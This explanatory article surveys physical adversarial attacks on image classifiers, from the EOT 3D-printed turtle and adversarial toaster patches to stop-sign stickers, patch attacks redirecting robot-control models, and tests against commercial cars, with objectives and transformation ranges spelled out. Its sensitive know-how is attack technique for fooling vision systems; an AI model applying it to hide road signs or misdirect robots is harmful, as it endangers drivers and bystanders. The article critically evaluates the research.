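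The publicity claimed more than these figures support. All four researchers belonged to a group called labsix, whose *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) described the turtle as "classified at every viewpoint" as a rifle and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle." A caption in the October paper made the same claim about the turtle, even though a table later in the paper gave 82%. The network did misclassify the turtle in 98 of the 100 photos. That would be enough for an attacker who wanted any mistake, but an attacker who needed the label "rifle" would have failed in 18.

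### Limits of the turtle experiment

The researchers chose viewpoints by walking around the objects and moving them up and down, so the photos are not a random sample. The percentages show that the attack works from many viewpoints, but not how likely it is to work from an arbitrary one. Two objects are also too few to estimate how well printed objects work in general, especially since results varied among the simulated ones.

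The white-box attack used gradients from the same Inception v3 network that labelled the photos. The results therefore do not measure how often another classifier would have mislabelled the turtle.

EOT offers no guarantee for views outside $T$. In practice, a rough model of the world was enough for some changes, since the optimisation used plain backgrounds and the classifier still labelled photos of the turtle in very different surroundings "rifle". But the distance between the simulated camera and the object varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. A road sign looks five times larger from 10 metres than from 50, and distance was central to Lu and colleagues' objection. The printed turtle is therefore good evidence against the claim that changing the angle defeats any attack, but weaker evidence against the claim about an approaching car.

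More recent evidence suggests that widening $T$ helps only up to a point. *AdvScene* (2026) describes tests of adversarial patches in reconstructed 3D scenes. Patches made without EOT worked from almost no view except the original, and EOT was the only technique tested that substantially enlarged the range of views from which patches worked. Most of the benefit came from geometric transformations. Increasing the simulated transformations from strong to very strong brought no consistent further gain.

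### Other uses of EOT

Some defences randomly alter each image before classifying it, so that an attacker can't know the alteration in advance. An attacker using EOT can treat these alterations as another distribution of transformations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used EOT to break several such defences, including one by Xie and colleagues that randomly resized and padded the image. Xie and colleagues had tested their defence against an attack optimised over a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and dismissed an attack over more patterns as computationally impossible. Inception v3 kept 32.8% accuracy in that test. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. Sampling new patterns at each step cut accuracy to 0% with a perturbation budget of about 8, even though they counted an attack as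 successful only if the network misclassified the image 10 times out of 10.

The same averaging works when the randomness is inside the network. Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of a network's units on each run. Averaging the gradients from 10 runs at each step of the attack reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

EOT has since become a routine check on randomised defences, and some now withstand it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that one randomised network kept 76.6% accuracy on small images under a set of attacks that included EOT, compared with 86.8% on clean images. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) points out that averaging reduces random variation but can't remove a fixed bias that a defence adds to its outputs.

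Attackers also use EOT to prepare for the resizing and cropping that many systems apply to uploaded images. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on one network, averaging over four random combinations of resizing and cropping at each step, and tested them on other networks. EOT raised the average success rate from 81.9% to 89.9% in their standard set-up, which included a smoothing step that made the changes less visible but weakened the attack. Without smoothing, EOT raised the rate only from 96.8% to 98.1%.

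Defenders can use the technique too. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) adapts the turtle method to video games. It optimises the textures of game objects over many rendered views so that cheating software fails to detect players or aims at decoys.

Perturbations that work across many views sometimes begin to look like the target to people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, noticed that Athalye's altered cat had developed features resembling a computer. They saw the same effect in images optimised to fool many networks at once, and in an experiment with 38 people, such images influenced the labels people chose after a brief glimpse. They cautioned that the image may be coming closer to fooling people, or it may be becoming a more genuine example of the target class, in which case the classifier's answer would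 be less of a mistake than it appears.

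## What did the adversarial patch take from this work, and what did it change?

The adversarial patch keeps the main idea of Expectation over Transformation, optimising for the average over many simulated views, but changes what the attacker controls. Athalye and colleagues recoloured one particular turtle, whereas *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced a sticker that an attacker can print and put beside any object to make a classifier output "toaster". The attacker doesn't have to touch the object or know what else will be in the scene.

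### The two objectives side by side

EOT maximises the average of $\log P(y \mid t(x'))$ over random transformations $t$ of the altered image or texture $x'$. The patch objective is

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{l \sim L,\; t \sim T,\; x \sim X}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big].$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $\hat{y}$ the target label, $X$ a set of training photographs, $T$ a range of rotations and scales, and $L$ a range of locations. The operator $A$ rotates and scales the patch, then pastes it over the photograph $x$ at location $l$.

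| | EOT for a printed object | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | the texture of one object | a patch of any shape |
| What the classifier receives | a rendered view of the object | a photograph with the patch pasted on |
| What the average covers | pose, distance, lighting, noise, colour error, plain backgrounds | rotation, scale, location, background photographs |
| What limits the change | a penalty on visible difference | the area of the patch |
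| What the attacker maximises | log-probability of the target label | log-probability of the target label |

Real photographs contain other recognisable objects, unlike the plain backgrounds used for the turtle, so the patch has to outweigh those objects and work whichever of them are present.

Replacing the small perturbation budget with a limit on area gives the attacker more freedom than it may seem. If a pixel value is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 255, the attacker can move it by 127.5 on average in the desired direction. A patch covering a tenth of the image therefore allows an average change of about 13 per value across the whole image, close to the printing experiment's largest budget of 16. In a linear classifier, the patch and a perturbation with that budget could shift the score by similar amounts. The comparison is rough because real networks aren't linear and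 a patch has to use one pattern for every image, though the patch also hides whatever was underneath it.

### One training step

A training step starts with random draws. The program might pick a photograph of a dog, a location near the top left corner, a scale that makes the patch a tenth of the image, and a rotation of 12 degrees. It transforms the patch and overwrites the pixels at that location:

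$$A(p, x, l, t) = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot t_l(p).$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, $t_l(p)$ is the transformed patch moved into position, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

The classifier then gives the combined image a probability for "toaster", and the program computes the gradient of the log of that probability with respect to every pixel. It ignores the gradients outside the mask, where the pixels belong to the photograph. Inside the mask, it traces each pixel's gradient back through the scaling and rotation to the patch pixels that produced it, just as EOT traces gradients from a rendered turtle back to its texture. The program changes the patch slightly in the direction that raises the probability, then randomly picks a new photograph, location, scale and rotation. Over many steps, a change that raises the probability only when the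 patch is placed on a photograph of a dog gains little.

Brown and colleagues suggested that the patch exploits the fact that ImageNet counts only one label per photograph as correct. A photograph may contain several things, so a network has to learn which one stands out most, and the patch can stand out more than any real object. They therefore expected an object detector, which labels each item separately, to report a toaster where the patch is and label everything else as usual.

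### Where the other ideas came from

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already shown that a single faint perturbation could make a classifier mislabel many different images. As Brown and colleagues noted, such universal perturbations change every pixel, which an attacker can't do to a scene in front of someone else's camera. Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary tests that universal perturbations do not automatically survive transformations. The patch objective averages over both images and transformations.

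Optimising one printed pattern over several images also predates EOT. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. They optimised each pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer, taken head-on. They also added a non-printability score, which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, give as

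$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|.$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the perturbation and $P$ is the set of colours the printer can produce. If a colour matches a printable one, its product is zero. With printable greys of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, a grey of 0.6 scores 0, a grey of 0.4 scores 0.04, and a grey of 0.9 scores 0.21. Adding the score to the loss pushes the pattern towards colours the printer can reproduce.

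Eykholt and colleagues used this score to design stickers for stop signs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, minimises

$$\lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big).$$

The last term is the average loss for the target label $y^*$ over images $x_i$ of the sign. The mask $M_x$ confines the perturbation δ to chosen areas, and $T_i$ moves it to match the position of the sign in each image. To choose the areas, the researchers optimised over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, then put the stickers where the changes concentrated. They shaped the stickers to look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore.

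Their images included real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels, as well as synthetically altered ones. They argued that purely synthetic transformations, as in EOT, can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues replied that photographing every object is laborious and that the method does not clearly extend to three-dimensional objects. Real photographs seem worth the effort for a flat sign that an attacker can photograph, but a patch meant for any scene needs a much wider range of backgrounds than one attacker could photograph.

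Black and white stickers made a classifier for US road signs classify a stop sign as "speed limit 45", the target label, at all 15 combinations of distance and angle that Eykholt and colleagues tested. Some results were close, with the network assigning 37% to the target label and 31% to "stop" at 5 feet and 45 degrees. The stickers also produced the target label in 84.8% of frames sampled from a car driven at up to 20 miles per hour. The researchers had cropped each image by hand to match the images used in optimisation. With partly random crops, the average rate of the target label was 70%.

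An object detector has to find the sign without such help. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) describes a test using data shared by the sticker researchers. Leading detectors still recognised the signs, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their method fooled the YOLO detector.

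### How well the patch worked

Brown and colleagues trained one patch jointly on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. This adds an average over models, so a pattern that exploits a quirk of one network gains little from the other four. They averaged the patch's success over the same five models, and for a black-box test they trained a patch on four and tested it on the fifth.

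*Adversarial Patch* tested each patch size on 400 images, enough to keep sampling error within about 5 percentage points, with the patch pasted at random locations. A photo of a toaster, pasted the same way as a control, was far less effective than the optimised patches, so the classifiers were not simply recognising a picture of a toaster. Black-box attacks succeeded reliably only with a large patch. The black-box test was also fairly easy, since all five models use the ImageNet labels and VGG16 and VGG19 are nearly the same design.

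The physical demonstration used a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16 labelled a photo of the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker added to the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the models used to train the patch. The researchers also posted a video of the demonstration but gave no success rate for printed patches.

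Printed patches worked less well on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app, which mislabelled the scene only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggested this might be because they had not optimised the patch for printing. The app also used an unfamiliar model, and the test can't separate the two possible causes.

The patch adapted EOT's objective but simulated fewer physical conditions in training, leaving out lighting, camera noise and colour errors. Brown and colleagues advised readers who printed their toaster sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of vertical, whereas the turtle's optimisation covered every orientation.

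### Does an attack need to be hidden?

Brown and colleagues argued that an attacker often has no reason to hide. Many systems process images without a person checking each one, and someone who notices a patch may take it for art. An attacker can also design a patch once and share it online for others to print. Brown and colleagues made disguised versions, including one with a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign, which kept much of the patch's effect.

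The argument matters for defences because most aimed to resist small perturbations. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) tested one of the best of these, a handwritten-digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues. Changing only the background around each digit left the digit easy to read but reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random line across a digit also fooled the classifier, typically within six attempts and without any knowledge of the network.

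Justin Gilmer was an author of both papers, and the second examines more broadly what attackers would do. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need an altered input that people could not distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. Subtlety might help an attacker avoid blame or delay discovery, but someone streaming a pirated boxing match can visibly crop the picture because the viewers don't mind.

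This supports visible attacks, but it also makes it unclear why an attacker would use machine learning. Knocking over a stop sign takes no expertise and hides it from every classifier, in any light and from any angle. At a checkpoint with human guards, a good prosthetic disguise would be more useful than adversarial glasses, which fool only the computer. Gilmer and colleagues added that self-driving cars must cope with missing signs because signs also fall down on their own.

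A patch is therefore most useful to an attacker who wants a particular wrong label and can't get it more simply. The obvious simpler method is to show the camera a picture of the target, which the patch experiment tested with a photo of a toaster. The patch worked better than the photo at the same size, but an attacker with room for a larger picture may not need a patch. A toaster label also does no obvious harm, so the experiment demonstrates a capability more than a realistic threat.

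### Patches in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks still average over random transformations, but they add more detailed models of the object, printer or camera. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put the patch in a narrow ring around the edge of a traffic sign, leaving its number or symbol uncovered. A neural network generates a ring for each sign, with penalties for colours and textures that stand out. Each training step averages over four random views:

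| Transformation | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation | −15 to 15 degrees |
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Brightness | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Contrast | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The method also discourages very dark and very bright colours, which printers reproduce poorly. Ji and colleagues printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, at angles of up to 15 degrees. The classifier they had attacked mislabelled 78.3% of the photos, and three others mislabelled 43.3% to 51.7%. Any wrong label counted as a success. The success rate fell with distance. They printed the examples that had transferred best in digital tests, so a random selection would probably have fooled the classifiers less often.

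*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked robot-control models, which take a camera image and an instruction and produce movements. The models in the study produce a plan before the movements. In one of them, GraspVLA, the plan includes a box around the object to pick up. The researchers optimised a printed patch to move that box to a different object, without changing the user's instruction.

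To simulate a patch lying flat on a table, they used a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix $H$ that maps each point $(u, v)$ on the patch to a point $(x, y)$ in the camera image:

$$\lambda \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = H \begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Dividing by λ, which can vary across the patch, makes the far edge look shorter than the near one. The rotation and scaling used in the original patch training can't produce this effect.

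Huang and colleagues also trained a small network to predict how printing and photographing would change the patch's colours, and applied it during optimisation. Sharif and colleagues had likewise used a map of their printer's colours, which corrects errors that repeat. Athalye and colleagues instead optimised over random colour errors, which helps the pattern tolerate errors that vary. *TRAP* combines a learned colour map with EOT, but the attacker needs calibration data for each set-up.

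In the physical tests, which were white-box attacks, the user asked the robot to pick up a carrot and the attacker wanted it to pick up a knife. With the patch uncovered on the table, the attack changed at least one step of the robot's plan in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in 5. When Huang and colleagues used the patch as a tablecloth with objects on top, one version succeeded in 19 of 50 trials and a less conspicuous one in 17. In simulation, moving a patch to a differently trained version of another robot model, MolmoAct, cut the patch's success rate from 48% to 18%.

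Training on several models at once also remains common. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained a patch on two detectors and tested it on a third, SSD. SSD's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, was 56.9 with a plain grey patch on the objects and 32.1 with the optimised one. Unlike the toaster sticker, this patch is meant to stop a detector from recognising the object it covers. The researchers showed example photographs of its effect in the physical world but gave no success rate.

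### Do these attacks work on deployed products?

Physical adversarial examples sometimes work on commercial cars, but much less reliably than on research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs, made without access to the car's model, that consistently fooled one commercial car's vision system in real driving.

Attacks had far less success in a broader test. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove four recent car models past stop signs and 25 mph signs altered to escape recognition. They used three published attacks, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and made one version of each attack with each of two publicly available detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations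 of attack, detector, car and sign.

Only two combinations worked, both in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average was 51.6% in the original researchers' tests of whether their attacks transferred to other models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and one used the sticker method. Wang and colleagues had to recreate the attacks because the original code was not public, but their versions performed about as well as the originals or better on research models. They estimated that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four.

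They proposed that part of the explanation is memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. If an attack has an independent chance $q$ of working at each of $n$ moments, then

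$$P(\text{hide}) = q^n, \qquad P(\text{create}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five moments, it hides a sign at all five about 3% of the time and creates a false one at least once about 97% of the time. Real video frames are not independent, so the actual gap may be smaller. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some white-box attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less.

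Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that twice failed to show a stop sign had it. Differences between the cars' models and the publicly available detectors probably matter too. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their 6.67% doesn't measure how often a printed pattern could make a car report a sign that isn't there, which is closer to what the toaster patch does.
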